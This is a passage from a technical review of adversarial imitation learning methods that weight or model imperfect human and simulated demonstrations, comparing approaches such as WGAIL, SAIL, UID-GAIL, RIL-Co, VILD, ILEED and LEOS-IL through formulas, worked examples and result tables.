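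Their first method, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), trains a classifier to predict c for the remaining demonstrations and then runs GAIL with the weights c/α. A labeled pair counts as good with weight c and as bad with weight 1 − c. If L1 is the loss for calling a pair good when it should be good, and L0 the loss when it should be bad, the average loss is

E[c · L1 + (1 − c) · L0] = E[c · (L1 − L0)] + E[L0].

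The last term does not contain c, so unlabeled demonstrations can help estimate it. This makes the classifier depend less on the few labeled examples.

Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the weights. The second method, IC-GAIL, avoids the prediction step by adding bad demonstrations to the policy's side of the comparison. Its discriminator compares the pool with the mixture α · p_policy + (1 − α) · p_bad. The mixture can match the pool only if the policy behaves like the good demonstrators. The method approximates p_bad by adding each labeled demonstration to the policy's side with a weight proportional to 1 − c.

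The experiments used five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. The demonstrations came in equal parts from a fully trained policy and two earlier snapshots of it, so about a third were optimal. A classifier trained beforehand on the demonstrations gave confidence scores to a random 20% of the data, in place of human judges.

Given the same demonstrations, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL both beat unweighted GAIL by a wide margin. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but came close to the optimal policy on four of the five tasks. When trained on only the labeled 20% of the demonstrations, GAIL also did better with weights than without them on every task, which is the clearest evidence that the weights themselves helped.

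IC-GAIL did better than its objective would lead one to expect. When α is small, the policy has little influence on the discriminator, so the researchers raised the policy's share of the mixture from about 0.33 to 0.7. With this change, a policy that achieved an exact match would take about 52% of its behavior from the weaker snapshots. The near-optimal results must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the policy could not reproduce such a mixture and learned only the best part of it.

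In one task, Wu and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 to the confidence scores, and both methods still worked well. They take this as a sign that the methods can work with human judges. But independent noise largely averages out over thousands of labels, while an error shared by all the judges does not, as the last columns of the table above show.

### Using the discriminator to judge its own training data

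Without quality labels, the weights have to come from the training process, which looks circular. The discriminator learns from demonstrations that all have the label 1, including the flawed ones, and researchers then use its output to find the flaws.

The discriminator's output has no fixed relation to demonstration quality. If the discriminator misclassifies a demonstration as policy behavior, the demonstration may be poor, because the policy is still poor, or excellent, because the policy has become good. *SD2AIL* (2025), which adds synthetic demonstrations to the expert's, uses the output in the opposite direction from most weighting methods. It trains more often on demonstrations with a large error, 1 − D, on the grounds that they are the most informative. A demonstration can also stay easy to recognize because the robot physically cannot copy it, a problem that *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware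 Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) addresses.

A method without labels therefore needs some further assumption that connects the discriminator's output with quality.

### Treating frequent actions as good

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, proposed WGAIL (weighted GAIL), which calculates weights from the discriminator and the policy. They first look for a distribution that would improve on the pooled demonstrations without straying far from them. To get it, they multiply each action's probability in the pool by an ideal weight of exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β sets the penalty for KL divergence from the pool.

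Demonstrations do not reveal A, so WGAIL borrows an idea from AIRL and uses the log of the demonstrated probability as an estimate of it. With D high for demonstrations, the weight becomes

w = [π · D/(1 − D)]^(1/(β + 1)),

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action. For an ideal discriminator, D/(1 − D) is the weighted probability of the action in the demonstrations divided by π. The policy cancels out, and the weight depends only on how often demonstrators choose the action.

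WGAIL thus avoids this circularity by assuming that better actions are more frequent. The paper notes that the new target is a lower-temperature version of the demonstrators' behavior. In the worked example with β = 1, the target takes the good action 73% of the time and H 27%, and random errors almost disappear. But if 60% of the demonstrators have the habit, the weights raise H from 54% to 63%. The researchers expect good demonstrations to cluster and mistakes to differ from one another. That describes random errors well, but people who share a systematic error also cluster.

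The researchers trained a policy on four simulated tasks and saved three snapshots, the last of which was optimal. The table shows how far the simulated body traveled when half the demonstrations came from the weakest snapshot and half from the best.

| Task | GAIL | 2IWIL | WGAIL | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 113.6 | 130.1 | 182.0 | 177.9 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 85.3 | 85.9 | 190.2 | 195.8 |
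| Walker2d (two legs) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11.8 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 18.6 |

The comparison with 2IWIL is somewhat unfair because every demonstration from a given snapshot got the same confidence score, based on the snapshot's average performance. The gains over GAIL are large on three tasks. But on five Atari games, the paper reports only minor improvements in four and concludes that neither method did well overall.

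The weights increased with quality. When each of the three snapshots supplied a third of the Ant data, the average weight was 0.007 for the weakest, 0.141 for the middle one and 0.587 for the best. This is possibly because a policy's actions usually become less random as it improves, so the best snapshot's choices are more concentrated and have high frequencies. The same calculation would also give a high weight to a person who always makes the same mistake.

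On Ant, the researchers also varied the share of optimal data. WGAIL and GAIL both failed when it was 0% or 12.5%. WGAIL was clearly better at 25% and 50%, and the two were about equal when all the data were optimal.

### Starting from a poor policy

Another way to avoid this circularity relies on the policy performing poorly early in training. Its behavior then resembles the poor demonstrations more than the good ones, so the discriminator can more easily distinguish the good demonstrations from the policy's.

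SAIL (selective adversarial imitation learning) uses this directly. Wang, Xu and Du (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations*, replaced the discriminator with a critic, which gives each behavior a score instead of a probability. Training widens the gap between the average scores of demonstrations and policy behavior, while a penalty keeps the scores from changing too steeply. After a short period of ordinary training, SAIL keeps only demonstrations that score at least K, or gives each a soft weight of

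w = 1 / (1 + exp(K − score)).

K starts at the median score, so about half the demonstrations count at first. It then falls toward the minimum, so by the end of training with keep-or-discard weights, the policy is learning to match all the demonstrations except a few outliers.

The researchers made two mixtures from six snapshots of increasing quality. The weaker mixture contained the first four, and the better one contained the first two and the last two. The next table gives the average total task reward.

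| Task and mixture | GAIL | Critic without weights | SAIL with soft weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, weaker | 36 | 1,210 | 1,729 |
| HalfCheetah, weaker | 326 | 462 | 4,035 |
| Walker2d, weaker | 1,623 | 2,170 | 2,278 |
| Ant, better | 2,610 | 2,638 | 3,289 |
| HalfCheetah, better | 3,747 | 3,437 | 4,415 |
| Walker2d, better | 2,907 | 2,193 | 3,105 |

The middle column helps separate the effects of SAIL's two changes to GAIL, the switch to a critic and the weights. With the weaker mixture, the critic accounts for most of the improvement on Ant, while the weights account for nearly all of it on HalfCheetah. On a fourth task, swimming, the methods' results hardly differed.

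None of these policies started out competent. The worked example shows how a competent start could matter, if its score is taken to be the log density ratio. With the uniform policy as the start, SAIL's initial soft weights would change the target from 59% good actions and 36% H to 68% good actions and 32% H. With the competent policy as the start, the good action would have the lowest score, and the weights would change the same original target to 42% good actions and 51% H. SAIL would therefore be a risky choice for a language model that already does the task better than its demonstrators.

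### Demonstrations as an unlabeled mixture

Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier from examples of one known class and an unlabeled mixture of both classes, such as a set of confirmed spam messages and an unsorted inbox. PUGAIL, from Orsini and colleagues' comparison, treats the policy's behavior as the unlabeled mixture. In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023) present UID-GAIL, which instead treats the demonstrations as the mixture and the policy's behavior as the known class.

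Let m be the share of the demonstrations that resemble the policy's current behavior:

p_demo = (1 − m) · p_rest + m · p_match.

The discriminator should output 1 for the rest and 0 for the matching part. Its average loss, or risk, is

R = (1 − m) · E_rest[−ln D] + m · E_match[−ln(1 − D)].

Nobody has separate samples of the rest. But the first equation can be rearranged to (1 − m) · p_rest = p_demo − m · p_match. Substituting this, and using the policy's own behavior in place of p_match, gives a risk that researchers can calculate:

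R = E_demo[−ln D] − m · E_policy[−ln D] + m · E_policy[−ln(1 − D)].

The difference between the first two terms estimates an average loss over the rest, which cannot be negative. In a small sample the estimate may still be negative, so the method replaces negative values with zero.

Minimizing this risk for a single pair gives D* = 1 − m/r, where r is the usual density ratio. UID-GAIL uses the reward −ln(1 − D), which then equals ln r − ln m, the log density ratio plus a constant. An ideal discriminator would therefore rank actions exactly as it would without positive-unlabeled learning. The formula holds only if every behavior is at least m times as common in the demonstrations as under the policy. An untrained policy does many things that no demonstrator did, so early in training the reward depends heavily on the limits of the actual network.

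The paper also proves that the process settles only when the policy matches the whole pool, mistakes included. It argues that the method helps before then because, while the policy is poor, the demonstrations that match it are mostly poor too. The remaining demonstrations are mostly good, and the policy imitates those first. Training therefore has to stop before the policy matches the whole pool, but the proof doesn't give a stopping point.

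The discriminators behaved as this account predicts. Both GAIL's and UID-GAIL's accepted optimal demonstrations, but GAIL's also accepted the poor ones, while UID-GAIL's often rejected them. The UID-GAIL discriminator's accuracy on the optimal demonstrations then fell during training, as expected if the policy was coming to resemble them.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks, with a quarter of the data from an optimal policy and the rest from three worse ones. They made the worse policies in two ways, by taking earlier snapshots or by adding random noise to the optimal policy's actions. They applied the method to two adversarial baselines. The method raised the score in all 12 comparisons, by 8% to 52%. Four of the six gains over GAIL were statistically significant at the 5% level.

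In a separate Ant test, WGAIL did best when half the data were optimal, but it performed about as well as GAIL when that share was below 25%. UID-GAIL stayed above GAIL down to 16.7%, the lowest share tested. Setting m to 0.7 gave the best results in most cases, whatever the true share of good data, which suggests that m is more a tuning setting than an estimate of anything in the demonstrations.

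### Assuming that good data are the majority

RIL-Co makes the most explicit assumption, which is that more than half of the demonstration data come from experts. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that, under this assumption, a discriminator can learn to separate good behavior from bad even though its labels show only whether the data came from the demonstrations or the learner.

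The proof requires a symmetric loss, in which the loss for calling an example good and the loss for calling it bad add up to a constant. The usual logarithmic loss is not symmetric. With a symmetric loss, an example that appears equally often under both labels has no effect on the discriminator.

Let α be the share of good behavior in the demonstrations and κ its share in the policy's behavior. RIL-Co adds bad demonstrations to the policy's side until they make up a share λ of it. Good behavior then makes up α of the examples with label 1 and κ(1 − λ) of those with label 0. After the two labels offset each other, what remains is a correct lesson of strength

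α − κ(1 − λ).

Without added bad demonstrations, λ is zero and the strength is α − κ. This becomes negative once the policy is better than the pool, and the discriminator then scores bad behavior above good, as in the worked example. With λ = 0.5, which Tangkaratt and colleagues use, the strength is α − κ/2. If α is more than one half, this stays positive however good the policy gets.

If only 30% of the data are good, the strength reaches zero when 60% of the policy's behavior is good, and further improvement would reverse the reward. In theory the policy would still end up better than its demonstrators, but it could not become an expert.

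This calculation requires examples known to be bad, which brings back the circularity. RIL-Co uses the demonstrations that a classifier rates lowest. The researchers warn that a classifier trained on its own predictions can become overconfident in its mistakes, so they split the demonstrations into two halves and train a classifier on each. Each classifier chooses the bad examples for the other. This helps with mistakes caused by chance features of one half, but a habit shared by many demonstrators appears in both halves, so both classifiers can make the same mistake about it.

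The researchers tested the methods on four simulated tasks, using 10,000 steps from the best snapshot of a trained policy and up to 7,500 from five weaker snapshots, so at most 43% of the data were bad. RIL-Co did best when the nominal share of bad data was 20% or more. GAIL tended to do better on clean data, perhaps because RIL-Co always has to treat some demonstrations as bad. Removing either the symmetric loss or the second classifier from RIL-Co made its results worse.

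The good data were always in the majority, so these tests don't show how the method fails. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that most earlier studies had this limitation. Its own method beat GAIL, WGAIL and a robust-imitation baseline in tests that included demonstrators who were right only 5% to 15% of the time.

### Added noise, weaker policies and people

How researchers produce bad demonstrations affects which methods appear to work. Random noise added to an expert's actions produces random errors. A weaker snapshot of a trained policy can make the same wrong move every time it reaches a particular situation, which is closer to a systematic error.

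In Tangkaratt and colleagues' experiments, VILD's performance depended on the kind of bad data. VILD assumes that each demonstrator behaves like the expert plus random noise. When the researchers added such noise to expert actions on Ant, VILD performed well and RIL-Co eventually matched it. When the bad data came from weaker policy snapshots, VILD did poorly even when only about 10% of the data was bad. The researchers suspect that a weak policy may repeat nearly the same action with little variation, which VILD would wrongly treat as a sign of expertise.

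The results for UID-GAIL are consistent with this. Both unweighted baselines scored higher on all three tasks with the noisy data than with data from the weaker snapshots, although the noisy demonstrators may have been better on average. A method that has succeeded only in tests with noisy data may therefore fail to correct a habit that many demonstrators share.

Weaker snapshots are still an imperfect substitute for human demonstrators. They come from early in the training run that produced the expert, so a starting policy is likely to resemble them. People have often practiced their mistakes for years, and there is no particular reason to expect an untrained robot policy to resemble those mistakes. This matters most for SAIL and UID-GAIL, which depend on the starting policy resembling the weaker demonstrations.

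Only the UID-GAIL paper tested its method on human demonstrations. Wang and colleagues used ten recordings from the public RoboTurk collection, in which people steered a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. They considered three of the ten optimal, based on total task reward. UID-GAIL learned better than the four methods they compared it with. This is encouraging, since the good recordings were in the minority, but one task with ten recordings is very little evidence. The researchers also did not examine what was wrong with the other seven, so it is unclear whether the method removed fumbles, detours or a shared habit.

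### Weighting parts of a demonstration

If a person fumbles the first step of a task but does the rest well, a single weight for the whole recording either keeps the fumble or discards the good part. Weighting each step separately, as 2IWIL and WGAIL do, avoids this in principle, but it is difficult to judge a single step without knowing what the person was trying to do.

*Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) assigns weights at an intermediate level, to subtasks such as picking up a coffee pod or closing a lid. The method filters data for a form of behavioral cloning and uses no discriminator, but its weights could in principle also be used in a discriminator's loss.

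The method first gives each demonstration a weight near 0 or 1, depending on how well its actions, path and end point agree with those of the others. It then uses only the accepted demonstrations to describe the typical range of each subtask, and measures how far every subtask in the dataset falls outside that range. Finally, it discards a fixed number of the most unusual subtasks. According to the paper, good demonstrations must outnumber bad ones, or the policy will probably learn the bad behavior.

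The demonstrations for the simulated tasks included real human mistakes. Five people aged 31 to 61 with no technical background steered a simulated robot arm after a short tutorial, and nobody asked them to make errors. The researchers combined these recordings with a larger number from an expert who co-wrote the paper. The table shows the success rate of policies trained on different selections of the data.

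| Task | All data | Without the known bad demonstrations | Whole demonstrations filtered | Subtasks filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut | 34% | 45% | 45% | 49% |
| Mug | 73% | 79% | 79% | 79% |
| Coffee | 73% | 81% | 74% | 76% |
| Kitchen | 79% | 77% | 87% | 87% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

Filtering clearly helped, but most of the gain came from filtering whole demonstrations. Filtering individual subtasks instead added only two percentage points on average, which is within the variation between training runs.

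The gain looks much larger on a real robot that had to put a toy-sized grocery item in a drawer and close it. The success rate was 15% with all the data, 45% after filtering whole demonstrations and 70% after filtering subtasks. For safety reasons, two authors recorded these demonstrations themselves, imitating typical user errors in a third of them. A policy trained only on the good demonstrations also succeeded just 15% of the time. Removing all the imitated errors should have helped if they were the main problem, so some of the improvement must have another cause.

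The researchers also tested whether the method could distinguish differences in style from mistakes. They collected 20 demonstrations of lifting a pot by its left handle, 20 by its right handle, and 20 with mistakes. The first stage of the method rejected all the faulty demonstrations and kept both styles, even though each style was no more common than the mistakes. However, the two styles together made up two thirds of the data, and the test did not include a mistake that most demonstrators shared.

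The method also requires developers to choose how many subtasks to discard. On the nut task, discarding more or fewer than 40 lowered the success rate. They can find the best number only by testing the resulting policies, which requires an independent measure of success. The method also relies on each recording dividing into a fixed sequence of subtasks, so it can misalign subtasks when a demonstrator notices a mistake and retries a step.

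## Modelling each demonstrator separately

The weighting methods above mostly treat the demonstrations as one anonymous pool. But datasets often record who made each demonstration, which lets a method compare demonstrators. In the worked example, names would show that H is a habit of some demonstrators and that the rest never choose it.

The simplest way to use demonstrators' names would be to train a separate policy and discriminator for each person, much as PARED trained a separate discriminator for each of its two audiences. Each model would then have only a fraction of the data, and developers would still have to choose among the resulting policies. Most researchers instead share one model across all demonstrators and add a few quantities for each person, which can describe style or skill.

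### A code for each way of doing the task

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extends GAIL to demonstrations that mix several behaviors without labels. The policy receives an extra input, the latent code c. At the start of each episode, the training program draws c at random from a short list of values and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. A policy could then pass every obstacle on the left when c is 0 and on the right when c is 1.

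Nothing in GAIL's objective stops a policy from ignoring the code, so Li and colleagues reward it for behavior from which the code is easy to guess. Mutual information measures how much a behavior τ reveals about c:

I(c; τ) = U(c) − U(c | τ).

Here U is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, before and after observing the behavior. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability of each code given the behavior, which is hard to obtain. A second network, Q, therefore estimates that probability, which gives a lower bound:

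E[ln Q(c | τ)] + U(c) ≤ I(c; τ).

With two equally likely codes, U(c) is ln 2, or 0.69. The bound is zero if Q gives both codes a probability of one half, and 0.69 if Q is always certain and correct. In practice, Q receives a single situation and action, and the policy's reward at each step includes a multiple of ln Q.

The researchers tested the method on human driving in TORCS, a racing simulator. They collected 80 demonstrations of taking a turn, in either the inside or the outside lane, and 80 of passing another car, on either the left or the right. After training, the two codes produced clearly different routes. Q also assigned almost all the turning steps and 81.9% of the passing steps in the human demonstrations to the correct route. On the passing steps, a standard clustering method scored 55.4% and an image classifier 90.8%.

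Ordinary GAIL did not separate the two ways of passing. Its policy passed on the right and then swung sharply to the left once it was ahead of the other car. The discriminator received one step at a time, so it could not detect that this combination never appeared in the demonstrations.

The paper attributes both routes to a single "expert", so the test separated maneuvers rather than people. In another test, the policy drove slightly farther than the human demonstrator, averaging 1,227 compared with 1,204. But that policy had no latent code and received an extra reward for speed, so the result doesn't show whether separating styles helps.

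### Separating behaviors without ranking them

A latent code can separate good behavior from bad without showing which is which. Suppose a policy with two equally likely codes matches the original pool in the worked example and makes its codes as easy to recognize as possible. One code then always leads to the good action, so a developer who picked it would get a perfect policy. The other leads to H 72% of the time, the good action 18% and random errors 10%.

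If 60% of the demonstrators have the habit, the roles reverse. One code always leads to H, and the other leads to the good action 82% of the time. In both cases, the purer code leads to the more common behavior.

In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) found this problem when they trained InfoGAIL on demonstrations of varying quality. On a small pendulum task, some codes produced good policies and others poor ones. On larger simulated robots, all the codes performed about equally, so the method had not separated skilled from unskilled behavior. Identifying the best code required the task's true reward, which developers who rely on imitation usually don't have.

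### A shared reward and a personal one

Another option is to split the reward itself. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, present REPRESENT, which gives each strategy i a reward of the form

R_i = R_task + b_i · S_i.

All strategies share R_task, while S_i covers the preferences specific to one strategy, and b_i sets its weight. The method has three steps:

1. For each strategy, a variant of AIRL learns a first reward and a policy from that strategy's demonstrations.
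2. The researchers add increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions and fit a smooth curve relating the noise level to the score under the first reward.
3. They train the shared and strategy-specific parts together so that each noisy trajectory's total reward matches the curve. One penalty keeps the strategy-specific parts small, and another term encourages each strategy's reward to be lower for the other strategies' demonstrations.

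Adding more noise usually makes performance worse, so the new reward can learn from the noisy trajectories what distinguishes better behavior from worse. A policy trained on that reward may then outperform the demonstrations. The penalty on S_i moves what the strategies share into R_task.

This split can't distinguish a mistake from a style. A mistake that only one demonstrator makes will tend to end up in that person's S_i, and developers can remove it by training a policy on R_task alone. This would also remove a good technique that only one person uses. A mistake that everyone makes would enter R_task, and adding noise would not expose it, because the first reward already gives the mistake a high score.

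The main tests used simulated demonstrators with two strategies each, made by stopping policy training early. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the shared reward had a correlation of 0.95 with the true reward. An earlier noise-based method, SSRR, reached 0.93 and 0.92 when trained on each strategy separately but only 0.58 when trained on both together. This is good evidence that mixing strategies can make a learned reward less accurate even when the same method works well on each one alone. On HalfCheetah, the demonstrations averaged 1,208, and a policy trained on the shared reward scored 3,540.

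Xue and colleagues also ran a small test with human demonstrations. Experimenters used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm and move a kettle to a burner, either by pushing its body or holding its handle. Scores were negative, and a score closer to zero meant the kettle stayed closer to its goal. The two sets of demonstrations scored −122.9 and −174.5, and a policy trained on the shared reward scored −106.5. The policies for the individual strategies scored −121.9 and −169.2, barely better than their demonstrations.

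REPRESENT needs a strategy label for every demonstration and assumes that each person uses only one strategy. This assumption held in the kettle test, where the researchers had defined the two strategies themselves, but it would fail for an operator who switches between strategies.

### Skill as noise around an ideal action

Estimating skill without quality labels requires a model of how people make mistakes. Tangkaratt and colleagues' method, VILD, uses the random-noise assumption described earlier. It estimates a reward function together with the typical size of each demonstrator's noise, and takes less noise to mean more skill.

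In the one-dimensional case, an action u that differs from the ideal action a adds

(u − a)² / (2 · v_i)

to the training loss, where v_i is the variance of demonstrator i's noise. An action by someone with a typical error of 0.1 therefore has 25 times as much influence on the estimated ideal as an action by someone with a typical error of 0.5. VILD can also sample the more skilled demonstrators' data more often when it trains the reward.

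A consistent mistake can look like skill under this model. Suppose the correct steering angle is 0. One operator averages 0 with a typical error of 0.5, while another steers close to 1, with a typical variation of 0.1. If both supply the same number of actions, the noise model alone fits best when the ideal angle is taken to be about 1 and the first operator is treated as unskilled. The best estimate moves back close to 0 only with three operators like the first. This supports the earlier suspicion that VILD can mistake a weak policy's repetitive actions for expertise.

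With ten simulated demonstrators whose errors were random noise, VILD did better overall than GAIL, AIRL and InfoGAIL. Its estimates of the demonstrators' skill were quite accurate, although less so for the weakest ones.

The researchers also used human demonstrations from the public RoboTurk collection. They cut each recording when the robot arm touched the object, so the task was only to reach it. VILD beat every method except InfoGAIL with its best code, which reached a similar final score sooner but was unstable. Reaching is probably a favorable test for VILD, because errors in it are likely to be imprecise movements rather than wrong decisions.

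### Skill that varies by situation

People are often good at one part of a task and poor at another. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, allow for this in a method called ILEED. It learns a list of numbers for each situation, describing which skills the situation requires, and a matching list for each demonstrator, describing how good that person is at each skill. Combining the two lists gives ρ, a skill level between 0 and 1. When there is a fixed set of actions, the model assumes that

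π_i(a | s) = ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions).

The demonstrator follows the ideal policy π* with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. For continuous movements, lower skill means a wider spread around the ideal action. ILEED is a form of behavioral cloning and has no discriminator, but its skill estimates could in principle supply weights for one.

In a simulated test with three consecutive tasks, each of three demonstrators had mastered a different task and acted almost at random in the other two. The best demonstrator scored 0.44 on average, and ordinary behavioral cloning scored 0.10. ILEED scored 0.70 by combining the demonstrators' strengths, but only 0.19 when it was limited to one skill level per demonstrator throughout.

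ILEED still assumes that errors are random, so it can't represent someone who reliably makes the same mistake. In the single situation of the worked example, it describes the people with the habit incorrectly whether they make up 30% or 40% of the group. At 30%, its best fit treats them as acting at random, which removes H from the learned policy. At 40%, its best fit treats nearly everyone as skilled, and the learned policy chooses H about 36% of the time.

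The scale of the skill estimates is also uncertain, because the same data can come from people who follow a precise policy 80% of the time or from people who always follow a less precise one. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED recovers the ideal policy if, among other conditions, the demonstrators err as the model describes, the skills each situation requires are known in advance, and these requirements overlap in a suitable way.

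ILEED was trained on seven selections of Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings of six people fitting a square nut onto a rod. It succeeded in 66.4% of trials on average, compared with 61.6% for a version of behavioral cloning with memory. The gain was about 7 to 8 percentage points when the data came from one pair of similarly skilled people, 3 to 4 points with two pairs, and zero with all six. One would expect a method that exploits differences in skill to gain more when skills vary more, so part of the improvement may come from something other than recognizing the better operators. With only three training runs per result, though, the pattern is uncertain.

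The second test on human data used chess endgames with only kings and pawns, taken from Lichess games by players rated between 1000 and 2000. The researchers sorted the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator, without giving ILEED the order of the groups. ILEED's skill estimates, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This order is correct, although the top two groups are practically tied. The test doesn't show whether ILEED could rank individual players, because the researchers had already grouped them by rating.

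The learned chess policy was poor but better than behavioral cloning. By the chess program Stockfish's evaluation, its average move lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns, compared with 4.00 for behavioral cloning and 12.30 for random moves. These averages count an inevitable checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns, so they mostly reflect rare, decisive blunders.

ILEED's main feature, modelling skill as varying by situation, did not contribute to these results. Beliaev and colleagues used it only in the simulated three-task test, because it had not improved performance in the other tests.

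### A wrong goal and imprecise choices

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, drop the assumption that errors are random. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator two quantities. The reward bias ε_i is the difference between the reward the person pursues and the true reward r. The precision k_i measures how reliably the person chooses actions that score well under that biased reward:

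π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(k_i · Q_i(s, a)),

where Q_i is the long-run value of an action under r + ε_i. A person with the habit H can now have high precision and a large bias, which describes a systematic error much better than random noise does.

Behavior depends only on the sum r + ε_i, so adding something to r and subtracting it from every person's bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. The method could even set r to zero and attribute all behavior to individual biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore penalize large biases. If the penalty is the squared bias and everyone counts equally, the shared reward becomes the average of the demonstrators' individual rewards. Averaging largely cancels biases in different directions but keeps a bias that most people share.

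The simulated tests used the favorable case, in which each demonstrator had an independent random bias. On Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the demonstrators were precise but biased. IRLEED reached 114% of the best demonstrator's score without any trial and error. ILEED reached 85%, and a similar method that pooled the demonstrations reached 99%.

One test of IRLEED combined a trained policy's demonstrations of two Atari games with recordings of people playing them. Adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 on Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 on Qbert, while the pooled method gained almost nothing. The human recordings came from web browsers and differed from the policy's in color and timing, and IRLEED treated all the human players as one source. The experiment shows a benefit from modelling two sources separately, but that benefit may have come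 from the recording differences rather than from differences in skill.

### Predicting who acted

LEOS-IL uses demonstrators' identities most directly. *Imitating the Imperfect*, the LEOS-IL paper, assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one worse. Demonstrator i's skill, α_i, is the share of their steps that come from the optimal policy.

The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a given step, meaning a situation and an action. Let x be the probability that the step is optimal, if optimal and worse steps are equally common to begin with. Let w_i be demonstrator i's share of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

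P(i | step) = w_i [α_i x + (1 − α_i)(1 − x)] / Σ_j w_j [α_j x + (1 − α_j)(1 − x)].

If the skills are known, this formula converts the classifier's prediction into x, the step's optimality score. For example, suppose two people supply equal amounts of data and have skills of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability that the first person produced a step is then 0.1 + 0.8x. A prediction of 90% gives an x of 1, 70% gives 0.75, and 50% gives 0.5.

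LEOS-IL also has to estimate each person's skill. It starts with random values, trains the scoring model through the formula, and sets each person's skill to the share of their steps that score above 0.5. It then repeats the training and re-estimates the skills. Sometimes the estimates collapse to nearly the same value for everyone, and the method starts again with new random values.

The policy's reward, −ln(1 − x), has the same form as GAIL's, but x estimates whether a step is optimal rather than whether it came from the demonstrations, as D does. The difference shrinks during policy training, when LEOS-IL also trains the scoring model to give low scores to the policy's own behavior and high scores to the highest-scoring demonstrations. This helps the model score behavior that no demonstration contains. Once the policy is good, however, this training also penalizes good behavior, as an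 ordinary discriminator would. LEOS-IL therefore stops changing its selection of good demonstrations once it has settled. Without this stop, its score on Ant fell from 6,085 to 2,130.

The researchers created six simulated demonstrators, each with 5,000 steps, by mixing a fully trained policy with an early snapshot. The trained policy's share ranged from 10% to 90% in the mixed-skill test and from 5% to 15% in the low-skill test. The table gives the average task reward at the end of training.

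| Task and skill | GAIL, all data | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal steps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mixed | 1,387 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 3,036 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, mixed | 77 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 949 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant, low | 1,440 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, low | 3,163 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, low | 37 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
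| Walker2d, low | 738 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

These are large improvements. On Ant, the early snapshot scored 1,266 and the optimal policy scored 6,766. GAIL trained on all the data did little better than the snapshot, while LEOS-IL came close to the optimal policy. At mixed skill, LEOS-IL performed about as well as GAIL did with every bad step already removed. It did less well on HalfCheetah, where the optimal policy scored 15,948.

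GAIL and WGAIL had no access to the demonstrators' identities, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of that information from that of the rest of the method. ILEED did use identities but scored only 1,428 on Ant at mixed skill. Its results also depended heavily on when training stopped. On Swimmer, its last five checkpoints averaged 17, but its best scored 345, above LEOS-IL's 305. Choosing that checkpoint would have required the true reward.

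Knowing which demonstrator produced a step is less informative about the step's quality when the demonstrators have low skill. In the mixed-skill group, an optimal step has a 30% chance of having come from the best demonstrator, and a bad step has a 3% chance. In the low-skill group, the figures are 25% and 16%, so LEOS-IL's first estimates were much worse in that test. On Ant, only 52% of the steps it scored as optimal were optimal, and it estimated skills of 0.15 to 0.25 when the true values were 0.05 to 0.15. It still ranked the demonstrators correctly, and further refinement during policy training raised the 52% to 98%.

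### What identity can correct

Knowing who acted can reveal a mistake even when most people make it. Suppose 60% of the demonstrators in the worked example have the habit. Earlier methods that relied on frequency would favor H. But the people who choose H almost never choose the good action, so either action is a strong clue to who acted. LEOS-IL's formula fits with skills of 0.95 for people without the habit and 0.05 for people with it. The good action then scores 1 and H scores 0, although H is more common.

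The random errors score 0.5 because both groups make them equally often, so they don't help identify who acted. A mistake that everyone makes equally often would also score 0.5.

A second solution, in which H scores 1 and the good action scores 0, fits just as well. Replacing every α_i with 1 − α_i and x with 1 − x leaves the formula unchanged, so no amount of demonstration data can determine which solution is correct. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check a few scored steps and reverses all the scores if most of those scores are wrong. The main experiments used five such checks, and on Ant a single one worked about as well. Because the choice of solution depends entirely on these checks, an expert who shared the habit would choose the wrong one.

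During policy training, LEOS-IL selects a fixed share of the steps as good, and this share also came from outside the demonstrations. The researchers set it to the true average, 50% in one test and 10% in the other, which developers with real data would not know. On Ant at mixed skill, selecting 30% lowered the score only slightly, to 5,809, but selecting 60% lowered it to 3,641. At low skill, selecting 20% instead of 10% lowered the score from 5,932 to 1,757. A low value is therefore the more cautious choice.

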